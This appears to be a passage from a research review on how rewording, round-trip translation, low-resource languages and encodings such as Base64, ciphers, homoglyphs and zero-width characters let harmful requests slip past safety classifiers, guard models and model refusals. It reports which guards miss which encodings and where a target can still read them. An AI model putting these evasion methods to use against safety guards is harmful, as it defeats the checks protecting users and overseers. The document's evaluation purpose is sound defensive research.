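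Later experiments control for some of these problems. *Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) avoided the question of equivalence by leaving each reply unchanged and adding a fixed sentence before or after it. Most of the judges also scored the same text repeatedly to show how often a verdict changed by chance.

Sentences that altered only the tone flipped 1.7% of Llama Guard 4's correct verdicts and 2.1% of those from GPT-4o-mini, a general model prompted to act as a judge. Both rates were four to five times the noise. Sentences that also added a claim, such as a false statement of purpose, flipped 5.3% and 6.2%. None of the sentences changed the verdicts of gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, an OpenAI guard model, by more than its own noise. Tone alone therefore has a small but real effect on some classifiers, and some apparent sensitivity to style is sensitivity to added content.

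Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, found even less sensitivity to rewording. They tested 19 guards that check each of an AI agent's actions before the agent carries it out. They reworded the user's request in six ways and compared how often each guard's verdict flipped with how often it flipped under a placebo, a trivial change in spacing. No general-purpose guard's flip rate exceeded its placebo rate by more than 1.4 percentage points, although the gap reached 3.5 points for ShieldAgent, a guard built for agents. The placebo was essential because gpt-oss-120b changed 12.7% of its verdicts on the spacing change alone.

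The two studies measured different things, so these figures are not directly comparable with the 36% to 75%, although they look far better. Demirkiran and Ernstberger counted each rewording separately and changed only the request, not the action being judged. The strongest guard in their test, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave identical verdicts when they withheld the request, so rewording it could hardly have mattered.

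### A round trip through another language

Round-trip translation produces paraphrases automatically, by translating a text into another language and back into the first:

T(x) = D(E(x))

For English text, E translates into the intermediate language and D translates back. *Lost In Translation* (Bhandari and Chen, 2023) lists other uses of round-trip translation, including grammar correction and quality checks on medical and legal translations.

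Round-trip translation changes the wording because the return translator works only from the foreign sentence. The translator can't tell from it whether the author wrote "begin" or "commence", so picks a likely English word. This tends to replace slang, odd spellings and rare synonyms with ordinary English, removing any cues they carried. Text that was already ordinary may barely change. For example, "How do I bake bread without yeast?" becomes "Wie backe ich Brot ohne Hefe?" in German and will probably come back word for word.

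Testers can produce more variation by repeating the round-trip translation. For *reWordBench*, a benchmark for models that score the quality of answers, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) translated English text into Spanish and back five times and rejected results that fell below a similarity threshold. They acknowledge that this does not guarantee the same meaning.

The intermediate language affects what gets lost. Turkish has a single pronoun for "he" and "she", so "She forgot her umbrella" can return as "He forgot his umbrella". Languages more distant from English may also leave more traces in the text. *ChatGPT as an Attack Tool* (2023) describes an experiment that used round trips to mark training examples so that a classifier could recognise them. Chinese worked better than German, probably because it is less closely related to English and harder to translate.

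Translating through a low-resource language causes more serious errors. *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale* (Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues, 2022) found that translation added toxic language in 0% to 5% of cases, depending on the output language, and most often in low-resource ones. *No Language Left Behind* (2022) lists other catastrophic mistranslations, including wrong names, numbers and units, and reversals of meaning. If the translation out of English drops the "not" from a warning, an accurate translation back will produce the opposite instruction in fluent English, and the correct label may have changed.

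Translation can also remove harm. *DetoxLLM* (2024) reports that toxic English texts scored low for toxicity after being translated into other languages and back. These texts also came back less similar to their originals than the non-toxic ones did. The translation had probably dropped some of the abuse, so the low scores are not clear evidence that the classifier failed. Current translation systems should do better. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) concludes that round trips with frontier models resist the usual weaknesses of back-translation, but its evidence is about how translation models rank against each other, not whether a given harmful request keeps its meaning.

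### Round trips as a test of classifiers

Round-trip translation is a different test from leaving a text in the intermediate language. If the text stays in Swahili, for example, the classifier's output may change only because the classifier handles Swahili poorly. After a round trip the text is in English again, so a changed output must come from the new wording, a translation error or noise. Failures on Swahili text therefore don't predict how the classifier will perform on text translated into Swahili and back.

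Few studies have directly tested safety classifiers on round-trip translations. The clearest recent test comes from Kim and colleagues, who used round trips to check their dialect data. GPT-5.4 translated the standard English prompts into dialect, and Gemini 2.5 Pro translated them back. OpenAI's moderation service classified the original and round-trip versions the same way in 98.9% of 23,067 pairs, and in 97.8% of the toxic pairs. Its recall fell by up to 4.6 percentage points on text left in dialect.

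The high agreement is only limited evidence of robustness, because the service flagged just 30% of the toxic originals, and most of the agreement on toxic prompts comes from prompts it missed both before and after translation. If every disagreement were a prompt that the service flagged before the round trip and missed afterwards, it would have lost about 7% of its detections. The real loss is probably smaller, since the average scores barely changed. Every back-translator the researchers could access refused 13 of the prompts, all from the most extreme categories, so a test that relies on language models for translation can omit some of the most important texts. Translating through an English dialect is also a much easier test than translating through German or Chinese, and there seem to be no comparable figures for guard models such as Llama Guard.

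Older work on sentiment classifiers suggests that round-trip translation can help a classifier as well as hurt it. Bhandari and Chen used six attacks that swap words or characters to make a classifier misjudge film reviews. They then translated the altered reviews into Spanish, German and French and back. On average, more than 66% of them stopped fooling the classifier after a round trip through at least one of the three languages, which is why some people also support the technique as a defence. If someone has altered a harmful message to avoid detection, translation may restore the ordinary words that the classifier learned to flag.

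## Translation into low-resource languages

When a message stays in Swahili instead of being translated back into English, both the classifier and the target model have to process Swahili. The greatest concern is low-resource languages, which have little text available for training models. Researchers define the term differently. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) classifies languages by their share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Languages above 1% are high-resource, and those below 0.1%, including Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba, are low-resource.

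The best-known early result comes from *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023). Translating unsafe English prompts into low-resource languages raised their success rate in bypassing GPT-4's safeguards from under 1% to 79%, according to a summary in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026). *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that the rate stayed below 15% for high-resource languages.

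Those figures describe a target model's refusals, which most later studies also measure. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body, describes it as unclear whether safety drops outside English because of the model, the classifiers around it, or both. Refusals, activation probes and guard models therefore need separate evidence.

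### Why safety learned in English may not carry over

Developers have few harmful examples in most languages. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (2025) notes that every public safety dataset in a 2024 review included English and only two were bilingual, in English and Chinese. Multilingual training sets often consist mainly of translations. In *PolyGuard*, Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained a guard model on 1.91 million samples in 17 languages, and 1.47 million of those samples were machine translations of an English dataset. The 17 languages include none of the six low-resource languages above.

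The simple filter that adds up evidence word by word would give the Swahili word for "exploit" no weight if it never occurred in training. Language models do better because they learn links between languages from ordinary text, but these links are uneven. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) found that safety training transfers better between related languages, such as Polish and Czech.

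A second possible cause is the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens before a model reads it. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, counted how many tokens a translation needs for each word of the English original. For the open model Qwen2.5-7B, they found 1.07 tokens in Mandarin and 8.19 in Telugu. They suggest that splitting a prompt into so many tokens may weaken the signal of harm at its end, where their probe reads it.

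The remaining two explanations concern the harm score. The model may represent harm less clearly in the new language, so that harmful and harmless messages get similar scores. Or it may represent harm well enough but give every message a lower score, so that a threshold chosen on English is too high.

An invented example shows how different these are. Suppose English harm scores average 4 for harmful messages and 0 for harmless ones, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the operator sets the threshold at 1.64 for a 5% false-positive rate.

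| | English | All scores shift down | Scores overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, harmful messages | 4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Average score, harmless messages | 0 | −2.5 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.856 |
| Recall at the English threshold | 99% | 44% | 44% |
| False-positive rate at the English threshold | 5% | under 0.01% | 5% |
| Recall after resetting the threshold to a 5% false-positive rate | 99% | 99% | 44% |

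The same drop in recall, to 44%, can happen in two ways, and recall alone can't distinguish them. If all the scores have shifted down, a new threshold repairs the classifier completely. If the scores of harmful and harmless messages overlap, catching 99% of the harmful messages would mean flagging about 80% of the harmless ones.

### Ten models in 79 languages

Migone (2026), in *Global Security Blind Spots*, tested ten widely deployed models in English and 78 low-resource languages. The main measure counts only requests that a model had handled safely in English:

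bypass rate = P(unsafe answer after translation | safe answer in English)

The models' average rates ranged from 21.9% to 44.4%.

Counting only requests that the model answered safely in English excludes failures that were already present before translation. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 10 of 100 requests in English and to 35 in Khmer, and 8 of the 35 had also failed in English. The raw failure rate in Khmer is 35%, but only 27 of the 90 requests answered safely in English failed in Khmer, so the bypass rate is 30%.

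Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025) is an earlier account of the research and describes about 210,000 outputs, or roughly 266 prompts per model and language. Welo Data sells multilingual evaluation, so it has an interest in finding large gaps. The prompts came from existing datasets, commercial systems translated them, people checked samples of the translations, and an automated grader judged the answers. In the worst-affected group of models, unsafe answers rose by 20 to 25 percentage points. Another group changed by less than 6 points, but only because its models were unsafe in every language, including English, so a simple before-and-after difference would make them look robust.

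Safety also varied by language family. Welo Data reports that the odds of an unsafe answer were 60% to 90% higher in Nilo-Saharan and Niger-Congo languages than in low-resource Indo-European ones. The relative difference in rates is smaller than the difference in odds. If 30% of answers in the Indo-European languages were unsafe, the rate in the others would be about 41% to 45%. Migone cautions that the ordering of languages shared by the models is confounded with translation degeneracy, because machine translation breaks down more in some languages than in others. The variation between models remained after every control.

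Testing only requests that got a safe answer in English doesn't fully isolate the effect of translation, because answers also vary by chance. A model might answer a borderline request unsafely 20% of the time in any language. If a tester samples one English answer, it will be safe 80% of the time, and the translated request will then have a 20% chance of counting as a bypass even though translation made no difference. Repeating the requests in English would show how much of a bypass rate comes from chance.

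The condition also makes models harder to compare. Nine of the ten models changed rank when Migone switched between three conditioning schemes that estimate the same quantity, although none of the answers had changed. A small example shows how the choice of requests can reorder two models:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests handled safely in English, out of 100 | 90 | 50 |
| Of these, unsafe after translation | 27 (30%) | 14 (28%) |
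| Requests that both models handled safely in English | 48 | 48 |
| Of these, unsafe after translation | 9 (19%) | 13 (27%) |

Model B looks slightly safer when each model is scored on the requests it handled safely in English, because it failed the harder ones in English and they are therefore left out of its translation score. On the requests that both models handled safely in English, Model A is clearly safer. The range of 21.9% to 44.4% is good evidence that translation causes failures in all ten models, but it would be a mistake to choose between two models by their places in that range.

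Other tests have found smaller effects. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B gave no unsafe answers to 75 English prompts and 35 unsafe answers (9.3%) to 375 prompts across five other languages. With only 75 English prompts, the true English rate could be as high as about 4%. Llama Guard 3 1B, a small guard model, judged the answers. Without a check on its errors in each language, some of the 35 could be safe answers it misjudged.

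*AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) tests 14 models on English prompts and on a sample in English and three other languages. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had perfect safety scores on both. The other 12 models scored an average of 0.03 lower on the four-language sample, on a scale from 0 to 1, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest drop, 0.12. Because a quarter of that sample is in English, the drop on the other three languages is a third larger than these figures. The results are encouraging for the strongest models, but three languages are a small part of the 78 that Migone tested.

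### Models that are least safe in English

Zhang and colleagues found that translation often has the opposite effect. They used MultiJail, a set of 315 prompts in ten languages, three of them low-resource (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese). They tested 61 configurations, each a model from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok or DeepSeek family with particular settings for the randomness of its answers. They ran every prompt ten times per configuration, and GPT-5.2 judged the roughly 1.9 million responses.

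Of the 61 configurations, 22 had their highest failure rate in English. Across its 16 configurations, Grok gave unsafe answers to an average of 22.0% of the English prompts and 12.3% of the Bengali ones. A model might seem safe in Bengali because it misunderstands the request, so the researchers checked Grok's answers for signs that it had misunderstood. These signs appeared in only 2.2% of cases, and correcting for them changed the failure rates by less than one percentage point.

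The 22 configurations comprise all 16 from Grok, all 4 from DeepSeek and 2 of the 5 from Claude. They are not independent, because each model ran under up to four settings, so they represent only about six or seven models. DeepSeek's overall failure rate was only 3%, which leaves little room for differences between languages.

A second dataset, XSafety, also produced 22 reversals, this time among 53 configurations, but they included eight new GPT configurations and no longer included eight Grok ones. A quirk of MultiJail is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern. The changes also suggest that whether a particular model is least safe in English depends partly on the prompts.

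These results are compatible with Migone's, because a bypass rate counts only changes from safe to unsafe. Suppose a model handles 70 of 100 requests safely in English. After translation, 21 of those 70 get unsafe answers, but 25 of the other 30 become safe. The bypass rate is 30%, yet the number of unsafe answers has fallen from 30 to 26. The model is less safe in English, but an attacker who knows which requests get safe answers in English can still get unsafe answers to some of them by translating them.

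Results for open models are similarly mixed. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), Olmo's unsafe rate on one benchmark rose from 0% in English to 13.7% after translation, while Llama was most vulnerable in English. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026), however, found that Llama-3.1-8B did worse outside English, refusing 97.5% of unsafe prompts in English and 69.5% in Turkish. Qwen2.5-7B refused unsafe prompts at a fairly stable rate across languages, but it became less useful for safe prompts, refusing 6.4% of them in English and between 13.0% and 23.7% in the other 11 languages.

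### Separating the sources of failure

A failure rate combines the safety of the model, the difficulty of the prompt and the effect of the language. To separate them, Zhang and colleagues borrowed item response theory, which psychologists use to estimate a student's ability and the difficulty of exam questions from the same set of answers. Here the students are model configurations, the questions are prompts, and a safe response counts as a correct answer. For prompt i, configuration j and language L, the model is

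P(safe) = σ(α_i[(θ_j + δ_jL) − (β_i + γ_L + τ_iL)])

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ_j | The configuration's general safety. A higher value makes safe answers likelier. |
| δ_jL | How much safer or less safe this configuration is in language L than in English. |
| β_i | How hard the prompt is to handle safely in English. |
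| γ_L | How much harder language L makes prompts in general. |
| τ_iL | How much harder this prompt is in language L than β_i and γ_L would predict. |
| α_i | How sharply the prompt separates safer configurations from less safe ones. |

In English, δ, γ and τ are zero by definition. For a configuration with θ = 1 and a fairly easy prompt with β = −2 and α = 1, the English total is 1 − (−2) = 3, which gives a 95% chance of a safe answer. If Swahili makes prompts harder in general (γ = 0.3) and this configuration is weaker in Swahili (δ = −0.5), the total falls to 2.2 and the probability to 90%. If this prompt also has a particular problem in Swahili (τ = 1.5), the total falls to 0.7 and the probability to 67%. With α = 2, every total would double, so the last probability would be 80%.

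The data alone cannot determine all of these values, because adding 1 to γ for Swahili and subtracting 1 from τ for every Swahili prompt would not change any prediction. The researchers therefore chose 40 anchor prompts that behaved similarly across languages and held their τ values close to zero. For the other prompts, they used a statistical prior that pulls τ towards zero unless there is good evidence in the responses for a larger value.

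In the fitted model, the Grok configurations without step-by-step reasoning had an average θ of −0.36, compared with 0.92 for all configurations, so they were less safe overall. Their δ values were mostly positive outside English, which means they were slightly safer in other languages than in English. Prompt-specific gaps were most common in two of the low-resource languages, Javanese and Swahili. After allowing for the overall difficulty of each language, 44% of the non-anchor prompts were harder in Javanese than in English, and 34% were harder in Swahili. The share was 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. Large gaps were more common for prompts about theft and weapons than for prompts about abstract harms such as discrimination.

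Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, although severe mistranslations, like that of the request about warming a car, caused some of the largest values. Because τ is what remains after accounting for the other terms, a large value shows that something about the prompt and the language is unusual but doesn't identify the cause.

The decomposition has some predictive value. When ranking responses in a language it had not been fitted on, the fitted model had an AUROC of 0.875, while predictions based on each language's past failure rate did no better than chance. On a new family of models, its AUROC was 0.834, lower than the 0.863 from looking up the past failure rate for the same prompt and language.

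### A readable signal and a missed refusal

Item response theory uses only a model's answers, but Aziz and colleagues also examined the internals of three open models, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, to test whether they fail to detect harm in low-resource languages or detect it and answer anyway. They gave the models harmful and harmless prompts in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of the harmful prompts in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource ones and 43.9% in low-resource ones. Between high- and low-resource languages, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 94.5% to 70.3%, and Qwen's from 85.6% to 28.8%.

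The researchers then looked for a direction in the models' activations that corresponds to harm. They averaged the activations at the last token of harmful prompts in the ten high-resource languages, did the same for harmless prompts, and subtracted one average from the other:

v = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / ‖μ_harmful − μ_harmless‖

A prompt's harm score is then s(x) = h(x)·v, where h(x) is its activation. When the researchers removed this direction from the activations, refusals of harmful prompts in high-resource languages fell to nearly zero in Qwen and to below 15% in the other two models. The direction therefore affects refusal.

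The same score still separated harmful from harmless prompts in low-resource languages, with an AUROC above 0.85 in most of them, but harmful prompts scored lower than in high-resource languages. This resembles the middle column of the invented example, where the scores shift down but the ranking is preserved. Adding the direction back made the models refuse more often, though low-resource prompts needed more of it. Resetting the threshold with one or two labeled examples of each kind often improved classification.

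Aziz and colleagues used these findings to develop a fix. A small classifier, calibrated on 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the language, determines whether to add or remove the harm direction. The difference between the refusal rates on harmful and harmless prompts rose from an average of 34 percentage points to 54.5. These prompts were not matched, which the harm gap requires.

They conclude that these models fail more because they don't act on a signal of harm than because they lack one. Their results also contain several exceptions. In Yoruba, Qwen originally refused 43.5% of harmful prompts and 39.8% of harmless ones, so it barely distinguished between them. For Llama, a classifier calibrated only on high-resource languages worsened the results. After the full repair, 67.8% of Qwen's remaining failures were prompts that the classifier had correctly flagged but the model answered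 anyway, which no threshold would have fixed.

### Harmless requests that look harmful

Balani and Panda object that the harmless prompts in that experiment were too easy to distinguish from the harmful ones. If harmful prompts are about crime and harmless ones about cooking, a probe can separate them by topic without representing harm. Balani and Panda trained a probe on English activations from Qwen2.5-7B, one of the models Aziz and colleagues used, and tested it on translations into nine languages.

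The easy test contrasts harmful requests from the AdvBench dataset with everyday instructions from the Alpaca dataset. A classifier using only prompt length had an AUROC of 0.688 on this test. The hard test uses XSTest, in which safe prompts, such as the question about killing a Python process, resemble dangerous ones. Length alone gave an AUROC of 0.534 there, close to guessing. The table shows the probe's AUROC, including its results on the hard test with a second model, Aya Expanse 8B. The table's last column is chrF, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely a text translated back into English matches the original in short character sequences.

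| Language | Qwen, easy | Qwen, hard | Aya, hard | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.998 | 100.0 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.995 | 72.8 |
| Spanish | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.992 | 76.6 |
| Vietnamese | 1.000 | 0.981 | 0.990 | 67.6 |
| Mandarin | 0.999 | 0.964 | 0.974 | 62.4 |
| Arabic | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.965 | 67.7 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.980 | 72.0 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.804 | 68.6 |
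| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.767 | 61.9 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.547 | 55.5 |

The probe worked almost perfectly in every language on the easy test. On the hard test, it still worked well in the high- and medium-resource languages, but its score fell to 0.786 in Swahili and 0.561 in Amharic. The 95% confidence interval for Amharic, 0.496 to 0.601, includes 0.5, the score expected from guessing.

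Balani and Panda describe XSTest incorrectly. They write that its 200 "harmful" prompts are safe requests that resemble unsafe ones, and that the 250 harmless prompts are the remaining safe ones. If that were true, both groups would be harmless and the probe would have no harm to detect. XSTest actually has 250 safe prompts designed to look dangerous and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. These counts match their two groups, so they probably labeled the data correctly but described it incorrectly. If so, the results stand, though this is worth confirming from their code.

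The two versions differ not only in their harmless prompts but also in their harmful prompts, which change from AdvBench to XSTest, and in the model layer the probe reads. The drop in AUROC therefore can't be due only to harder negatives, but this doesn't affect the contrast between languages on the hard test.

Poor translation could also explain the drops in Qwen's AUROC. Across the nine languages, lower chrF went with larger drops (correlation −0.75), but without Amharic the correlation weakened to −0.46 and was no longer statistically significant. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese have nearly the same chrF, yet the drop was 0.208 in Telugu, 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese. After controlling for chrF, resource tier still correlated with the drop (about 0.70, p = 0.038).

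This control can miss a word translated in the wrong sense, as when "seal" became "Siegel", and the label of an XSTest prompt can depend on such a word. For example, a verb for "kill" that applies only to living things would change the meaning of the Python question. Native speakers would therefore need to check the translations, especially in Amharic and Telugu.

Token count was harder to rule out. After the researchers controlled for chrF and tokens per word, the correlation between resource tier and the drop fell to 0.28 in Qwen and 0.42 in Aya, and neither was significant. Token count was also not significant after controlling for chrF and tier. Hindi fits the token explanation poorly because it needs slightly more tokens per word than Amharic in Qwen (5.34 versus 5.16) but lost only 0.069. Nine languages, three in each tier, are too few to separate causes that tend to occur together.

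Both studies could be right about the prompts they used. A model may represent blatant harm in Swahili well enough for a recalibrated threshold to catch it, but lose the distinctions needed to tell that a question with alarming words is harmless. Recalibrating an activation probe would then recover many detections but cause false alarms on those harmless questions. The evidence still comes from a few small open models. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) extends this kind of work to Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, but it too uses a single model and relies on machine translation.

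### Guard models on the same requests

In one of the few direct comparisons of guard models across languages, Kumar and colleagues ran several models on English prompts and on the multilingual versions of the same benchmarks. The figures are F1 scores out of 100, measured against one of the two sets of safety labels they used.

| Guard | MultiJail, English | MultiJail, multilingual | XSafety, English | XSafety, multilingual |
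|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 79.92 | 78.14 | 60.84 | 25.70 |
| Aegis-Defensive | 90.91 | 79.52 | 66.59 | 35.47 |
| MD Judge | 91.21 | 38.47 | 69.00 | 17.22 |
| DuoGuard | 89.18 | 41.84 | 61.16 | 26.03 |
| OpenAI moderation | 82.59 | 66.94 | 58.02 | 22.48 |
| Google moderation | 83.14 | 80.85 | 50.44 | 41.84 |
| PolyGuard (Qwen2.5) | 93.93 | 86.44 | 72.07 | 35.33 |

Every guard did worse on the multilingual versions, but English scores did not reliably predict the size of the drop. On MultiJail, MD Judge outperformed Llama Guard 3 in English but did far worse in the multilingual test. F1 understates this difference. If every MultiJail prompt counts as harmful, precision is 1 and recall equals F1/(2 − F1), so MD Judge's recall would have fallen from about 84% to 24%, and Llama Guard 3's only from 67% to 64%.

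The choice of benchmark matters almost as much as the choice of guard. Llama Guard 3 lost less than 2 points on MultiJail but 35 on XSafety. PolyGuard, which was trained on multilingual data, had the best multilingual score on MultiJail but lost nearly 37 points on XSafety, where Google's service did better. Kumar and colleagues suggest that Google's service led because XSafety's prompts are shorter than the samples they used to train PolyGuard. If so, some of the apparent language problem may come from the combination of language and prompt length.

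The multilingual scores are averages over high- and low-resource languages, so they may hide larger failures in particular languages. PolyGuard's training data covers five of MultiJail's nine non-English languages, but not Swahili, Javanese or Bengali. Newer guards such as Qwen3Guard reportedly cover many more languages, but *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* points out that their multilingual data still relies substantially on machine translations of English safety data. MultiJail also has hardly any harmless prompts, so a guard that flagged everything in Swahili would score very well on it.

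## Encodings and character substitution

A message translated into Swahili may contain words that appeared in a classifier's training data, since people write in Swahili. An encoding turns the message into something people rarely write by hand, such as a string of digits or a computer program. How much of the message a classifier can still recognise depends largely on how the encoding changes the input tokens.

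### Four kinds of encoding

Tokenizers are usually built with byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the pair that occurs most often in a large sample of text. Common words become single tokens, while rare strings stay split into short pieces. A classifier learns to recognise harm from these tokens, so breaking up familiar tokens removes some of the evidence it uses.

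Look-alike and invisible characters break up tokens without changing what a person sees. *Data interference* (Di Cristofaro, 2025) discusses homoglyphs, characters that look the same or nearly the same but have different code points, the numbers computers use to store characters. Replacing the Latin "a" (U+0061) in "bread" with the Cyrillic "а" (U+0430) gives "breаd", which looks unchanged, but a tokenizer with a token for "bread" can't use it and has to build the word from fragments. Inserting zero-width spaces, which take up no room on the screen, has much the same effect. With one between each pair of adjacent letters, "bread" still looks like five characters but has nine.

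Reversible codes such as Base64 replace the whole text. Base64 takes three bytes at a time and writes them as four characters, so "bread" becomes "YnJlYWQ=". Adding a space in front of the word shifts the grouping and changes the result to "IGJyZWFk". A classifier that has learned one encoded spelling of a word may therefore miss the others. Hexadecimal, binary and Morse code are also reversible codes, but they encode each character separately.

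Simple ciphers replace letters by a fixed rule. A Caesar cipher, for example, moves every letter the same number of places along the alphabet. This preserves spaces and word lengths but leaves hardly any familiar words. Zychlinski and Kainan (2025), in *Broken-Token*, show the effect on tokenization using 613 characters of the "I have a dream" speech. GPT-4o's tokenizer splits the plain text into 128 tokens, averaging 4.8 characters each, and the Caesar version into 294, averaging 2.1.

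Restating a request as program code or formal notation changes the genre of the text rather than its characters. The request might become data in an unfinished program or a problem in set theory. The tokens are mostly ordinary, but they appear in a kind of text that safety datasets probably seldom label as harmful. A program can contain the original words, but a language model usually has to write the mathematical version and may lose part of the meaning. Formal notation is therefore the least certain of these encodings to preserve the correct label.

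### What two guard models flagged

*Unread or Unenforced* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 exactly reversible transformations on Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, using 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching topics. Each encoded request came after a sentence naming the encoding. The table shows how many of the 100 harmful requests each guard flagged.

| Change to the request | Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard |
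|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 99 |
| Look-alike letters | 92 | 75 |
| Invisible characters between letters | 83 | 71 |
| Full-width letters | 85 | 0 |
| Extra marks attached to letters | 79 | 25 |
| Letters replaced by invisible counterparts | 0 | 0 |
| Words in reverse order | 65 | 73 |
| Letters in reverse order | 0 | 0 |
| Base64 and six other codes | 0 | 0 |
| Five letter-substitution ciphers | 0 to 2 | 0 |

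These guards still flagged most requests written with look-alike letters, so broken tokens alone did not defeat them. They missed almost all requests written in codes or ciphers. With 100 requests, a count of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%.

The two guards are similar in size but differ sharply on full-width letters, the wide forms of the alphabet used alongside Chinese and Japanese characters. WildGuard's 25 for extra marks is less impressive than it looks, because the guard flags 45 of the 100 harmless requests in plain text.

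### The decode gap

Whether anyone can exploit one of those zeros depends on the target model. The decode gap is the difference between what the target can read in encoded text and what the classifier recognises in it.

| Can the target read it? | Does the classifier recognise it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The classifier can flag the request as it would in plain text. |
| Yes | No | The request gets through, and the target can act on it. |
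| No | No | The request gets through, but the target cannot act on it. |

An attacker benefits only when the target model can read the text and the classifier can't, so the risk depends on both models. Llama Guard 3 flagged none of the Base64 requests, but it is fine-tuned from Llama-3.1-8B, which can't decode Base64 either, according to *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026). If the guard protects that model, missing these requests does little harm.

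In the same experiments, however, the larger targets Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B answered 20.9% and 17.8% of 150 Base64 requests with responses that scored above 0.3 for harmfulness, on a scale from 0 to 1. A guard that can't read Base64 would leave a real but fairly small gap in either model's protection. None of the models tested could decode ROT13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places.

Establishing that a target model can read an encoded request is harder than it sounds. In *Blind, Not Weak*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model that takes text and images, to restate encoded requests in plain English. It restated none of the Base64 requests correctly, and when asked to answer them it gave a harmful answer to only 1 in 100, which fits the case where neither model can read the text. With requests embedded in program code, it restated only 4 of 100 correctly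 but gave harmful answers to 59. When asked to restate these requests, it tended to describe the program and overlook the request inside it, but completing the program reassembled the request. A tester who relied on restatement would have wrongly concluded that this encoding was safe to ignore.

A guard that answers "safe" to an encoded harmful prompt might still represent the harm internally, or it might be unable to decode the text at all. More safety training could help in the first case but would do little in the second. *Unread or Unenforced* tried to distinguish the two cases by training a probe on each guard's activations for plain prompts and then applying it to encoded ones. By an ordinary significance test, the probe appeared to detect harm in 17 of the 19 encodings for Llama Guard 3 and in 12 for WildGuard.

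Most of those results did not hold up under stricter checks. The harmful prompts averaged 86 characters and the harmless ones 74, so a probe could do fairly well by tracking length. One of the general models behind the two guards could not decode 12 of the encodings at all, and the other could not decode 14. After the researchers controlled for these and other problems, the probe's results held up for only three encodings with Llama Guard 3 and four with WildGuard, none of them a code or cipher.

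The clearest remaining case was text with invisible characters between the letters. The probe detected harm but the guard answered "safe" for about 8 of every 100 harmful prompts with Llama Guard 3 and 7 with WildGuard. This is weak evidence because the probe, at the threshold used, also flags a quarter of harmless prompts. Llama Guard 3 missed 17 of every 100 harmful prompts and WildGuard missed 29, so the probe would have flagged about 4 and 7 of those misses even if the guards' activations had contained no information about the harm.

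### Mismatched generalization

The best-known explanation for why encodings work is about target models and dates from 2023. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, observed that a model learns its general abilities from a vast and varied body of text, but gets its safety training on a much smaller and narrower set. It can therefore follow instructions in forms for which nobody has trained it to refuse. They called this mismatched generalization. (Their other explanation, competing objectives, covers prompts that set a model's helpfulness against its safety training.)

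Wei and colleagues' main example was Base64. GPT-4 probably learned Base64 from the web, but its safety training was unlikely to include harmful requests written in it. On 32 harmful requests, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 3% in plain text and 34% in the most effective Base64 test. Claude v1.3's rate rose from 0% to 38%. GPT-4's greater ability made it less safe on this kind of text than GPT-3.5 Turbo, a smaller model that gave harmful answers to only 3% of the requests in the same Base64 test. Of GPT-3.5 Turbo's responses, 91% were unclear, which Wei and colleagues attribute to its not understanding the input.

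The 34% represents only 11 answers, and its 95% confidence interval is roughly 20% to 52%. GPT-4's rates in the other Base64 tests were between 6% and 16%. Wei and colleagues also had no access to the models' training data, so they could confirm the hypothesis only indirectly.

They also concluded that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, because a less capable filter may fail to recognise a threat that the model can act on. They called this safety-capability parity, and warned that GPT-5 might follow instructions in ROT13, which GPT-4 could not do reliably.

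Newer results support the claim about capability for the strongest models. Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than a tenth of its normal score on the science tests by Zhu and colleagues, most of which used ciphers. Small open models often still can't read such text, which leaves no mismatch to exploit. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports further experimental support for the idea that safety training covers less than a model's abilities do.

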